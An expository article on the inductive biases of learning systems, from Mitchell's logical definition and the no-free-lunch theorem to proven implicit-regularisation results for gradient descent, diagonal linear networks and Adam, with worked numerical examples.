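# Formal and informal descriptions of the inductive biases of neural networks

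## What an inductive bias is and why every learner has one

An inductive bias is anything, other than agreement with the training data, that makes a learning system prefer one function over another. A function here assigns an output to every possible input, including those the system did not see in training. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, and it is unrelated to what statisticians call the bias of an estimate. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, start from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

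Their example is a learner that has to work out which toy blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. If it favours size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it may conclude that cubes are stable. Both rules fit both examples, but they make different predictions about a small blue sphere, and the examples don't show which prediction is right.

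The same ambiguity arises on a much larger scale with neural networks, the models behind today's language and image systems. Many different functions fit the training data perfectly but behave differently on new inputs, and training arrives at one of them, often a useful one. Nobody writes down the preference that leads to this result, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They describe it sometimes with a formula and sometimes with a phrase such as "prefers smooth functions".

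### Five labelled inputs, eight functions

*Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) gives an example small enough to write out in full. Each input is a string of three bits and the output is a single bit, so there are eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. The training data give the output for five of the eight inputs. The table shows those five outputs beside three rules that reproduce all of them.

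| Input | Training label | Odd number of 1s | Exactly one 1 | First bit is 1, or the other two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 256 functions, eight agree with the data, one for each way of filling the three blanks. On each blank, four of the eight give 0 and four give 1. Whatever three outputs a learner predicts, it therefore gets an average of one and a half right across the eight functions, the same as coin tossing. A learner that goes only by agreement with the examples can do no better than guess. Most people would pick one of the first two rules in the table, because of a preference they had before seeing the examples.

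The example is typical, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows with a general count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m labelled inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unlabelled input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. More data reduce the number of functions that fit, but the remaining functions are still split evenly among the possible outputs at each unlabelled input.

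Restricting a learner to a small family of functions doesn't remove the need for an inductive bias, because someone has to choose the family. A function from a small family is less likely to fit the data by accident, but two families of the same size can each contain a function that fits. Ebtekar and his co-authors give an example using functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, and three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the family of straight lines and the second to the family of cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Each family has 361 members, so anyone who chooses the straight lines must have a reason other than size, and that reason is an inductive bias.

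### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave this kind of argument its best-known form, as a comparison between learners. If we score any two learning algorithms by their mistakes on inputs outside the training set, the first beats the second on as many target functions as the second beats the first. This holds even if the first is cross-validation, which picks the candidate that does best on held-back examples, and the second is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that for questions with two possible answers, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50%. The result depends on how one scores mistakes, since Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that some algorithms do have an advantage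 over others under squared error.

The obvious objection to relying on the no-free-lunch theorem is that real tasks are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that weighting all functions equally means assuming that the next label is still fifty-fifty, however many examples one has seen. On their reading, the theorem is true but of little interest, because it shows only that all learners are equal in a universe where learning is impossible. Goldblum and his co-authors add empirical evidence. Almost every function drawn uniformly is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the full list of its outputs. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most sets of labels shrank to well below the size of a plain listing. For the image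 datasets, they could reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

Wolpert argued that a non-uniform world could favour one algorithm as easily as another, so the user must show that the world suits the algorithm in use. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask instead why anyone should accept the uniform distribution. An appeal to past success does not settle the matter either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single data point in a larger problem, predicting which function comes next, and the same counting argument applies to that larger problem. They imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function and survive a day only if they give the right output for that day's input. If the first population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

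A weaker statement that involves no averaging survives the dispute. For any learner that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and also that every such learner must have an inductive bias. A bias is then good or bad only relative to the tasks the learner is used for. Wolpert later made this exact in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), with a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how "aligned" it is with the real distribution of targets. The compressibility of real data helps to explain why a learner with the right sort of preference succeeds, though it does not refute scepticism about induction. Neural networks succeed, so they must have a preference that suits real data at least in part.

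### How a neural network is specified and trained

Everything that goes into making a neural network is known. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists an architecture, a dataset, an objective, and a learning rule together with a starting point.

The architecture is the network's fixed structure. In a common type, the ReLU network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each result, and replaces negative values with zero, so it turns x into max(0, Wx + b). A last matrix converts the final layer's values into the output. The entries of all the matrices and offsets are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with d layers of w units each, p inputs and s outputs has w²(d − 1) + wd + wp + ws parameters (Madhow and Wang, 2026, *Deep lifts*). For example, a network with three layers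 of 100 units, ten inputs and one output has 21,400.

The objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the training labels, for instance the average squared difference. Training starts from parameters drawn at random. Gradient descent then computes the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

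θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which L increases fastest, and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a random part of the data at each step.

Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data. A network with 21,400 parameters and a thousand training examples will typically have a vast number of interpolating solutions, which are parameter settings that fit every example. With squared error, the loss is zero at all of them, so the loss alone cannot decide between them. The architecture does not exclude those that generalise poorly either, because, as Madhow and Wang recall, overparameterised networks can fit even randomly assigned labels. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the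 statistical theory, adopts the working hypothesis that the training algorithm determines which solution is reached.

A network's parameters are distinct from the function it computes, and much of what follows depends on this distinction. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. In a ReLU network, doubling every weight and offset that feeds a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it also leaves every output unchanged. Larger networks have far more of this redundancy. If weights can take only finitely many values, a large network can compute the same function as a given small one in exponentially many ways, a fact that Madhow and Wang build on.

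Some functions therefore correspond to many more parameter settings than others, so drawing parameters at random does not give every function the same probability. The even split among the eight functions in the table depended on counting each function once. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) explains in Bayesian terms that a probability distribution over parameters induces a distribution over functions, which governs how the model generalises.

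### Where a network's bias comes from

Architecture, training procedure and data all contribute to a network's inductive bias. The first two correspond to Gordon and desJardins's distinction between representational bias, which defines the set of candidate rules, and procedural bias, which determines the order in which the learner searches them. Three decades later, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) makes the same distinction for a family of image generators, in which the architecture determines the class of functions and the optimiser selects one function from it.

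An architecture can rule functions out, but it can also allow a function and make it hard for training to find. Wilson calls ruling functions out a restriction bias, and he calls a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well a soft bias. He argues that architectures can induce soft biases too. The training procedure includes the random starting point, the step size, the use of SGD and the choice of loss.

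The data belong on the list for two reasons, even though Mitchell's definition does not count agreement with the data as bias. The selection of examples determines which rules remain candidates, and earlier training on other data sets the parameters from which later training starts. That starting point is a bias for the later task.

A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how the sources of inductive bias act together. A network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. A standard network of three fully connected layers learned location, and its accuracy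 fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, could not have learned this rule. Training on pictures with the shapes in random places would also have prevented it. The location rule therefore can't be attributed to the architecture or the data alone, since changing either would have prevented it.

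### Formal and informal descriptions

A description of a bias is formal if it is precise enough to derive what the learner will output on unseen inputs. An informal description states a tendency, which helps us guess the learner's outputs but doesn't determine them.

Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) informally describe the bias of backpropagation, the standard method of computing the gradient in a network, as "roughly - smooth interpolation between data points". If two positive examples have no negative example between them, the trained network will tend to label the points between them positive. This description is useful, but we can't use it to predict how wide a gap the network will bridge or what number it will output in the middle.

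For a formal description, suppose the model f(x) = w₁x + w₂x² has one training example, f(1) = 1. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits. A preference modelled on one of Wilson's examples penalizes higher powers of x more heavily by selecting, among the pairs that fit, the one with the smallest value of 2w₁² + 4w₂². This gives w₁ = 2/3 and w₂ = 1/3, so the prediction at x = 2 is 8/3. Someone who knew only that the model "prefers low powers" would correctly expect a value closer to 2, which the straight line gives, than to 4, which the pure square gives, but could not calculate the exact value.

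The same bias can have both kinds of description. Jin and Montúfar (2020) studied gradient descent on wide ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, trained with squared error. Informally, they found a bias towards smooth functions, much like the one in Riddle's notes. Formally, they showed that the trained function is close to an interpolating spline, a curve that passes through the data points and is as smooth as possible by a stated measure. The spline depends on the function the network computed before training and on the distribution of its initial parameters. This formal description is more specific than Riddle's phrase, which is vague but applies to almost any network, while the formal one holds for one narrow class. Textbook writers once hoped to describe every learner's bias formally, as a set of assumptions that, together with the training data, logically imply each prediction.

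## The logical definition and where it breaks down

Mitchell gave a much stricter definition than his 1980 one in his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. In the chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, which deals with learners that answer yes or no, he defines the inductive bias of a learner L as any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every target c, every set D of training examples of c and every input x,

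(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D)

The target c is the function that gives the right answer for every input, and D is a list of some inputs, each paired with c's answer. The x on the left describes the new input, and L(x, D) is the label that L gives it after training on D. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means that the statement on its right can be proved from those on its left. "Minimal" means that B contains only what the proofs need.

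A learner's inductive bias, B, is what someone would have to assume about the target to prove the learner's predictions on unseen inputs from its training examples. Mitchell compares the learner with a theorem prover that receives the same examples and new input, with B as a premise. The two systems give identical outputs. B doesn't have to appear in the learner's code, and it may be false, in which case some of the learner's predictions will be wrong.

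### A learner whose bias is one sentence

In Mitchell's example, a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport only on some days. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and five other attributes have two values each, so there are 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible days, of which the learner sees four.

| Attribute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
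| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoyed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The learner considers only conjunctive rules, such as "sunny with strong wind", which require particular values for some attributes and ignore the others. There are 973 of these rules, including one that labels every day "no", out of 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) possible yes/no functions on 96 days.

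An algorithm called candidate elimination keeps every rule that agrees with all the examples. The three days Aldo enjoyed have only sun, warm air and strong wind in common. A rule can therefore require any combination of these three but nothing else, which leaves eight rules. Day 3 had strong wind and Aldo did not enjoy it, which eliminates the rule that requires only strong wind and the rule that requires nothing. The algorithm labels a new day only if the six remaining rules all give it the same label. The table shows how they label four new days.

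| Surviving rule | Sunny, warm, strong wind | Rainy, cold, light wind | Sunny, warm, light wind | Sunny, cold, strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, warm, strong wind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sunny, strong wind | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Warm, strong wind | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sunny, warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sunny | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Output | Yes | No | Undecided | Undecided |

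The bias B of this learner is the assertion that the target is one of the 973 rules. If B is true, the target must be one of the six survivors, because it also agrees with the training examples. All six accept a sunny, warm day with strong wind, so the target accepts it too, and the label "yes" follows by deduction. On a sunny, warm day with light wind, three rules accept and three reject. The target could be "sunny", which accepts the day, or "sunny with strong wind", which rejects it, so no label follows from B and the algorithm gives none.

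If B is false, the algorithm may find no rule that fits the data. Suppose Aldo enjoys both sunny and cloudy days, and the learner sees one sunny, one cloudy and one rainy day that are otherwise the same. Any rule that accepts the first two must ignore the sky, so it also accepts the rainy day, which Aldo did not enjoy. The computer scientists Russell and Grosof showed more generally that committing to a hypothesis space, the set of functions a learner considers, is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence.

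Another algorithm in the same chapter, Find-S, is already hard to capture with ordinary logic. Find-S keeps only the most specific rule that fits, here "sunny, warm and strong wind", and predicts "no" for every day the rule doesn't cover. To deduce these predictions, Mitchell adds the assumption that every day is a "no" unless the learner's other knowledge entails otherwise. He calls this a form of default reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, unlike in an ordinary proof. After day 1 alone, Find-S would predict "no" for day 2, because the humidity differs. If B had strictly proved that prediction, B would contradict the data once day 2 was labeled "yes".

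### The same definition applied to a neural network

Mitchell (1997) offers no set B for networks trained by backpropagation. In a later chapter, *Artificial Neural Networks*, he writes that their bias is hard to characterise precisely because it "depends on the interplay between the gradient descent search" and the way the weights cover the functions that the network can represent. He roughly describes the bias as "smooth interpolation between data points", a phrase that reappears in Riddle's lecture notes.

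He also explains why smoothness is plausible. The networks he describes use sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near its centre. When the weights are close to zero, the whole network therefore computes a very smooth, nearly linear function. It can represent sharply curved functions only after the weights have grown. Training that begins with small weights thus starts with smooth functions, but this doesn't determine which function it ends with.

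One possible cause of the difficulty is that networks can express almost anything. Mitchell describes a two-layer network that can compute any yes/no function on a finite set of inputs. It has one hidden unit for each possible input, which switches on for that input alone, and an output unit that switches on when the hidden unit for any "yes" input does. For Aldo's days, 96 hidden units are enough. The assertion "the target is a function this network can compute" is then true of all 2⁹⁶ targets, so it doesn't entail a label for any unseen day.

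This rules out one candidate for B, but others remain. A learner that excludes no function can still have a bias that we can state. For example, ID3, a program that learns decision trees, can represent every yes/no function on its inputs. In his lecture slides for the textbook (1997), Mitchell asks whether that makes ID3 unbiased and answers "Not really", because it favors short trees and trees with the most informative attributes near the root.

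Graded preferences of this kind don't fit ordinary deduction, but they can fit non-monotonic logic. In *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, Grosof and Russell (1990) wrote preferences for the most specific or the most general rule as prioritised defaults, which are assumptions that hold until something contradicts them. They also encoded candidate elimination's assumption about the hypothesis space in a form that weakens when observations contradict it. They left open how to prove theorems efficiently in this logic, and what justifies the defaults and their priorities. To describe a neural network's bias this way, we would first have to find out its order of preference.

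Networks also require some such logic because they give an output for every input, even before training. If B strictly proved those outputs, it would determine the entire target before any data arrived, and the first example that disagreed with the untrained network would contradict it. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so B would still satisfy the definition, but only because B and the data together would prove every label and its opposite.

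The definition also assumes that the data and the new input determine the label. But backpropagation starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end in different local minima, which are settings from which no small step reduces the error, and the two networks may label a new input differently. Mitchell suggests training several networks and either keeping the one that does best on held-back examples or averaging their outputs as a "committee". The definition still applies if we fix the seed, the learning rate and the number of steps, and treat each combination as a separate learner. Each learner then has its own B, but people usually want to know what the Bs have in common, and this doesn't tell them. A definition that gave each label a probability would work better than one that requires a proof of a single label.

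Wrong labels break the logical account. A single one defeats candidate elimination. If someone records day 2 as a day Aldo did not enjoy, no rule fits the data, because any rule that accepts days 1 and 4 can require only sun, warm air and strong wind, and day 2 had all three. Backpropagation still produces a network, because a wrong label only changes the error that training reduces. But Mitchell recommends choosing the network with the lowest error on held-back examples, and its outputs may differ from some of the training labels. In that case, no B consistent with those labels could prove the network's outputs. This problem matters less for overparameterised networks trained until they reproduce every label, including the wrong ones.

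That leaves the search procedure, which is part of Mitchell's own explanation. Riddle (1999) contrasts candidate elimination, which searches an incomplete hypothesis space completely, with ID3, which searches a complete space incompletely. Candidate elimination's bias comes entirely from its hypothesis space, while ID3's comes entirely from the order of its search. A bias that comes from a procedure can still correspond to a statement about the target, as Find-S shows, but it becomes hard to state when the procedure only approximates a simple preference.

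For example, Haussler (1986) proved in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* that it is NP-hard to find the conjunctive rule that fits the data with the fewest conditions, so there is probably no fast method that always works. He therefore used a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the condition that eliminates the most remaining negative examples. If a rule with p conditions fits m examples, the greedy method finds one with at most about p ln m + 1 conditions. "Prefers short rules" describes this method only approximately, and we would have to follow its steps to predict which rule it will choose. Gradient descent presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale. This is the most serious of the obstacles because we can't remove it by changing the logic or fixing the seed.

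### Why some B always exists

The definition arguably can't fail for a learner that has a fixed seed and reproduces its training labels, because we could run the learner on every possible training set and list its answers. Each entry would have the form "if the training set is exactly D, then the label of x is L(x, D)", and together the entries would entail every prediction. The word "exactly" allows the answers to change as the data grow. Minimality doesn't exclude the list, because a set with no superfluous assertions can still be enormous.

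*Solomonoff induction*, a 2026 paper on a universal theory of prediction, similarly concludes that any predictor can be seen as having some simplicity bias, because any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length. In the same way, one can define a trivial regularisation function that gives its lowest value to whatever solution training reached.

The main problem with the list is that it doesn't help us predict what the network will do, and a shorter version has the same problem. The list is long because each of Aldo's 96 days can be in the training set as a "yes", in it as a "no", or absent, which makes 3⁹⁶ training sets, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. We could replace it with the training program, its random seed, and the sentence "the target is whatever this program outputs". This also entails every prediction, but to carry out the proof we would have to train the network and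 look at the answer.

Neither version tells us when to trust the network, either. We can check "the target is a conjunctive rule" against what we know about Aldo, and expect trouble if he likes both sunny and cloudy days, but we can't check "the target is whatever the program outputs" in this way. Mitchell also wanted to use B to compare learners. A learner that only memorises its examples needs no assumptions, candidate elimination needs one, and Find-S needs that one and another. We can only compare lists of outputs entry by entry, and a deliberately perverse learner's list is just as valid as a sensible learner's.

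When people say that the logical definition fails for neural networks, they should therefore mean only that nobody has found an assertion about the target that applies to neural networks in general, can be stated without running the training, and entails their predictions. This is a narrower claim than that no B exists, and it leaves open whether such an assertion exists for particular kinds of network.

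### Looser definitions

Researchers had looser ways to describe bias before Mitchell's textbook appeared. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, a review of the field, distinguishes two general forms. With a restricted hypothesis space bias, the learner assumes that the target belongs to a limited set H. With a preference bias, it ranks the hypotheses and looks for a high-ranking one that fits the data. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* adds search bias, because an algorithm that builds a single decision tree from the top down may return different trees depending on its search strategy, regardless of its preference for small trees.

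Restrictions were attractive partly because they led to guarantees. Dietterich explains a result by Blumer and colleagues that needs only a short calculation. Suppose that a hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it agrees with m randomly drawn examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. If H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any such bad one survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. This chance is below δ whenever

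m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

With 20 yes/no attributes there are 3²⁰ conjunctive rules, since a rule can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. The formula shows that 250 examples are enough for 95% confidence that any of these rules that fits them is wrong on at most 10% of inputs. If H contains every function of the 20 attributes, the formula gives more than seven million examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs.

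Haussler extended this approach to infinite hypothesis spaces. He measured bias by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. For example, if each hypothesis labels the points inside some interval on a line "yes" and all other points "no", the hypotheses can label two points in all four ways. They can't label three points in every way, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

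Haussler applied the measure to the "effective hypothesis space", which contains only the hypotheses that an algorithm may output for a given type of target and number of examples. The measure can therefore capture an algorithm's preferences among hypotheses as well as restrictions on which ones it can express. For example, his greedy method can express long rules, but given m examples of a target with p conditions, its effective space contains only rules with up to about p ln m + 1 conditions.

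The dimension measures how strong a bias is, but not which functions it favours. The straight lines and the cubics in Ebtekar and colleagues' example form families of equal size, yet they make different predictions. The dimension also helps little with large networks. A network that can fit any labels on its m training inputs has a VC dimension of at least m, which is too high for a useful guarantee. Its effective hypothesis space on real tasks might be much smaller, but to find out we would need to know which functions gradient descent reaches.

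Dietterich expected an overly large network to fit the training data easily but classify new inputs badly. Large networks have since often generalised well. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models, learning theorists were surprised that the hard limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the soft constraints within it. Wilson goes further and calls restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since we want a model to be able to represent any solution that could describe the data. Two critics in the debate, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the distinction between soft and hard constraints makes sense for learning. Haussler's greedy method gives them some support, because its preference for short rules acts as a limit on their length.

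The distinction between representational and procedural bias comes closer to describing Mitchell's difficulty. Gordon and desJardins divide procedural bias into the operators that lead from one hypothesis to the next and an ordering of the hypotheses. In a neural network, the gradient step is the operator and the loss supplies the ordering. But all interpolating solutions have the same loss, so the loss can't rank them, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and which steps it takes. Gordon and desJardins noted in 1995 that few researchers had studied how representational and procedural biases interact. Mitchell attributes the missing B to such an interaction.

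A complete preference ordering would still be enough to predict a network's outputs. We would find the first function in the order that fits the data and evaluate it at the new input. The learner in the earlier example was designed to use such an ordering, defined by the quantity 2w₁² + 4w₂², to select one curve through a single data point. Gradient descent on the training error alone never computes an ordering, so we have to prove that it reaches the solution the ordering puts first.

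## Models whose bias can be written as a formula

For a few kinds of model, researchers have written down a regularisation function R, which assigns a number to every parameter setting, and proved that training ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest R. We can then calculate the trained model's output on a new input without training it. Most of these functions are norms, which measure the size of a list of weights. For example, the weights (3, 4) have a Euclidean or L2 norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, an L1 norm of 3 + 4 = 7 and a max-norm of 4.

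### Linear regression

A linear model computes f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, multiplying each part of its input by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose we train it by gradient descent on squared error, starting with all weights at zero. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number proportional to the model's current error on it. Each step therefore adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weight vector is always a weighted sum of those inputs.

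If the steps are small enough, training converges to an interpolating solution w of this form. Any other interpolating solution can be written as w + v. Both solutions give the same outputs on the training set, so v·x = 0 for every training input x. Since w is a weighted sum of training inputs, v is also perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the interpolating solutions.

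If the only training input is (1, 2), with label 5, each step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights, and training ends at (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) also fit, but their norm is 5, compared with about 2.24 for (1, 2). On the new input (1, 0), the trained model outputs 1, while the weights (5, 0) would give 5. On (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the training input, the trained model outputs 0 regardless of the training label. Find-S similarly outputs "no" for every day its rule doesn't cover.

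If training starts somewhere else, it reaches the interpolating solution nearest to the starting point. From (4, 0) it ends at (4.2, 0.4), which gives 4.2 on the input (1, 0).

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) extends the result to a single neuron σ(w·x) whose activation function σ is strictly increasing, such as a sigmoid. To fit a label y, w·x must equal σ⁻¹(y), which is again a linear condition on w, and each training step still adds multiples of the inputs to w. The proof uses gradient flow and assumes that training converges to zero error. The result doesn't cover a ReLU neuron, which is flat for negative values of w·x and whose bias has no such formula.

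### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss instead of squared error. If the label y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), which is never zero. Once the weights classify every example correctly, doubling them always reduces the loss further, so they grow without limit and training can't end at a solution of smallest norm. But the predicted label depends only on the sign of w·x, and therefore only on the direction of the weights.

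Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction this is. Their data are linearly separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. The weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all weights with y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The classifier ŵ leaves the widest possible gap, or margin, between its boundary and the nearest training example. It is also the solution found by a support vector machine, an older method that maximises the margin explicitly.

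The margin matters because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score y w·x grows, so eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have much effect. Suppose there are two training examples, (2, 1) and (6, 1), both labelled "yes". At zero weights they have the same score, so the first step points along their average, (4, 1). A classifier with that direction rejects the new input (−1, 3), because −4 + 3 is negative. As training continues, (6, 1) gets a much higher score than (2, 1) and its contribution fades. The weights turn towards (2, 1), and a classifier with that direction accepts the new input, because −2 + 3 is positive.

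This turn is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why classifiers can keep improving long after they label every training example correctly. Because the turn is so slow, a network trained for a realistic time may also be some distance from the solution in the formula.

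The theorem requires a small enough learning rate, a loss with an exponential tail, and a classifier without an offset. If we add an offset b in the usual way, by appending a constant 1 to every input, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖², which generally gives a different boundary from that of a standard support vector machine.

### The same functions with different wiring

The architecture can change the norm even when it leaves the set of available functions unchanged. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a "diagonal" linear network,

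f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

It can compute every linear function and no others, exactly like linear regression, and its effective weights are βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Training adjusts u and v, all of which start at the same value α, so β starts at zero. The authors proved that if gradient flow on squared error reaches an interpolating solution, that solution has the smallest value of

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

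For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives nearly the same solution as minimizing the Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows only slightly faster than |z|, and as α approaches zero the solution approaches the one with the smallest L1 norm. The table shows the solutions for the training input (1, 2) with label 5. The first effective weight is also the network's output on the new input (1, 0).

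| Starting value α | First effective weight | Second effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (L2 limit) | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| Approaching 0 (L1 limit) | 0 | 2.5 |

The gradient for each uᵢ contains a factor of uᵢ, so each parameter grows in proportion to its current size. In this example the second input is twice the first, so the relative growth rate of u₂ is twice that of u₁. If both parameters start tiny, they must grow by a large factor before the network fits the label, and by then u₂ is much larger than u₁. If they start large, they need to change by only a small fraction, so the difference in growth rates has little effect.

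This difference can decide whether the model generalises. Woodworth and colleagues consider data with d input variables, of which only r affect the label. The L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. With a thousand variables and five relevant ones, that is roughly 35 examples versus 1,000, ignoring constant factors. But the L1 solution can be hard to reach in practice. Their bounds guarantee a close approximation to it only when α is exponentially small, whereas a polynomially large α is enough for the L2 solution.

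### Other optimisers and other norms

Changing the optimiser can also change the norm. Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length. Sign descent instead limits the largest change to any single weight, so the best step changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* that, for linear classifiers with any number of classes, an optimiser that takes the steepest step as measured by one of a large family of norms ends up maximising the margin relative to that same norm.

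In the example with (2, 1) and (6, 1), sign descent always increases both weights equally, so its direction is (1, 1), while gradient descent's approaches (2, 1). The sign-descent classifier gives the new input (−2, 3) a positive score and outputs "yes", while the gradient-descent classifier gives it a negative score and outputs "no". The model, the training data and the loss are the same in both cases.

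Sign descent is closely related to Adam, a widely used optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, with a small constant ε added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Without the averaging and ε, the result is the sign of the gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximises the margin relative to the max-norm when there are two classes, and Fan and colleagues extended this to more classes. Both theorems apply to Adam without ε, with each step computed from the full training set.

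With any fixed positive ε, however, earlier theorems show that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile the results by tracking the classifier over time. At first the gradients are much larger than ε, so Adam behaves like sign descent and nearly maximises the max-norm margin. As the loss falls, the gradients become much smaller than ε, so the denominator is almost constant and Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient.

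The classifier changes much later than the steps do, because the weights have already grown large and small steps barely change their direction. If the step size falls as 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a time proportional to the square of log(1/ε), while reaching a given Euclidean margin takes time that grows as a power of 1/ε. In experiments on eight synthetic datasets with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two solutions remained when Adam's steps had become strongly gradient-like. The theorem without ε may therefore better describe a run of ordinary length, even though the actual algorithm includes ε.

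Adam's bias can also change when each step uses only part of the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier even without this late change. For general datasets, the paper studies a simplified version of the algorithm and finds that it maximises a margin whose norm depends on the data. By contrast, Signum, a version of sign descent with averaging, maximises the max-norm margin for any batch size.

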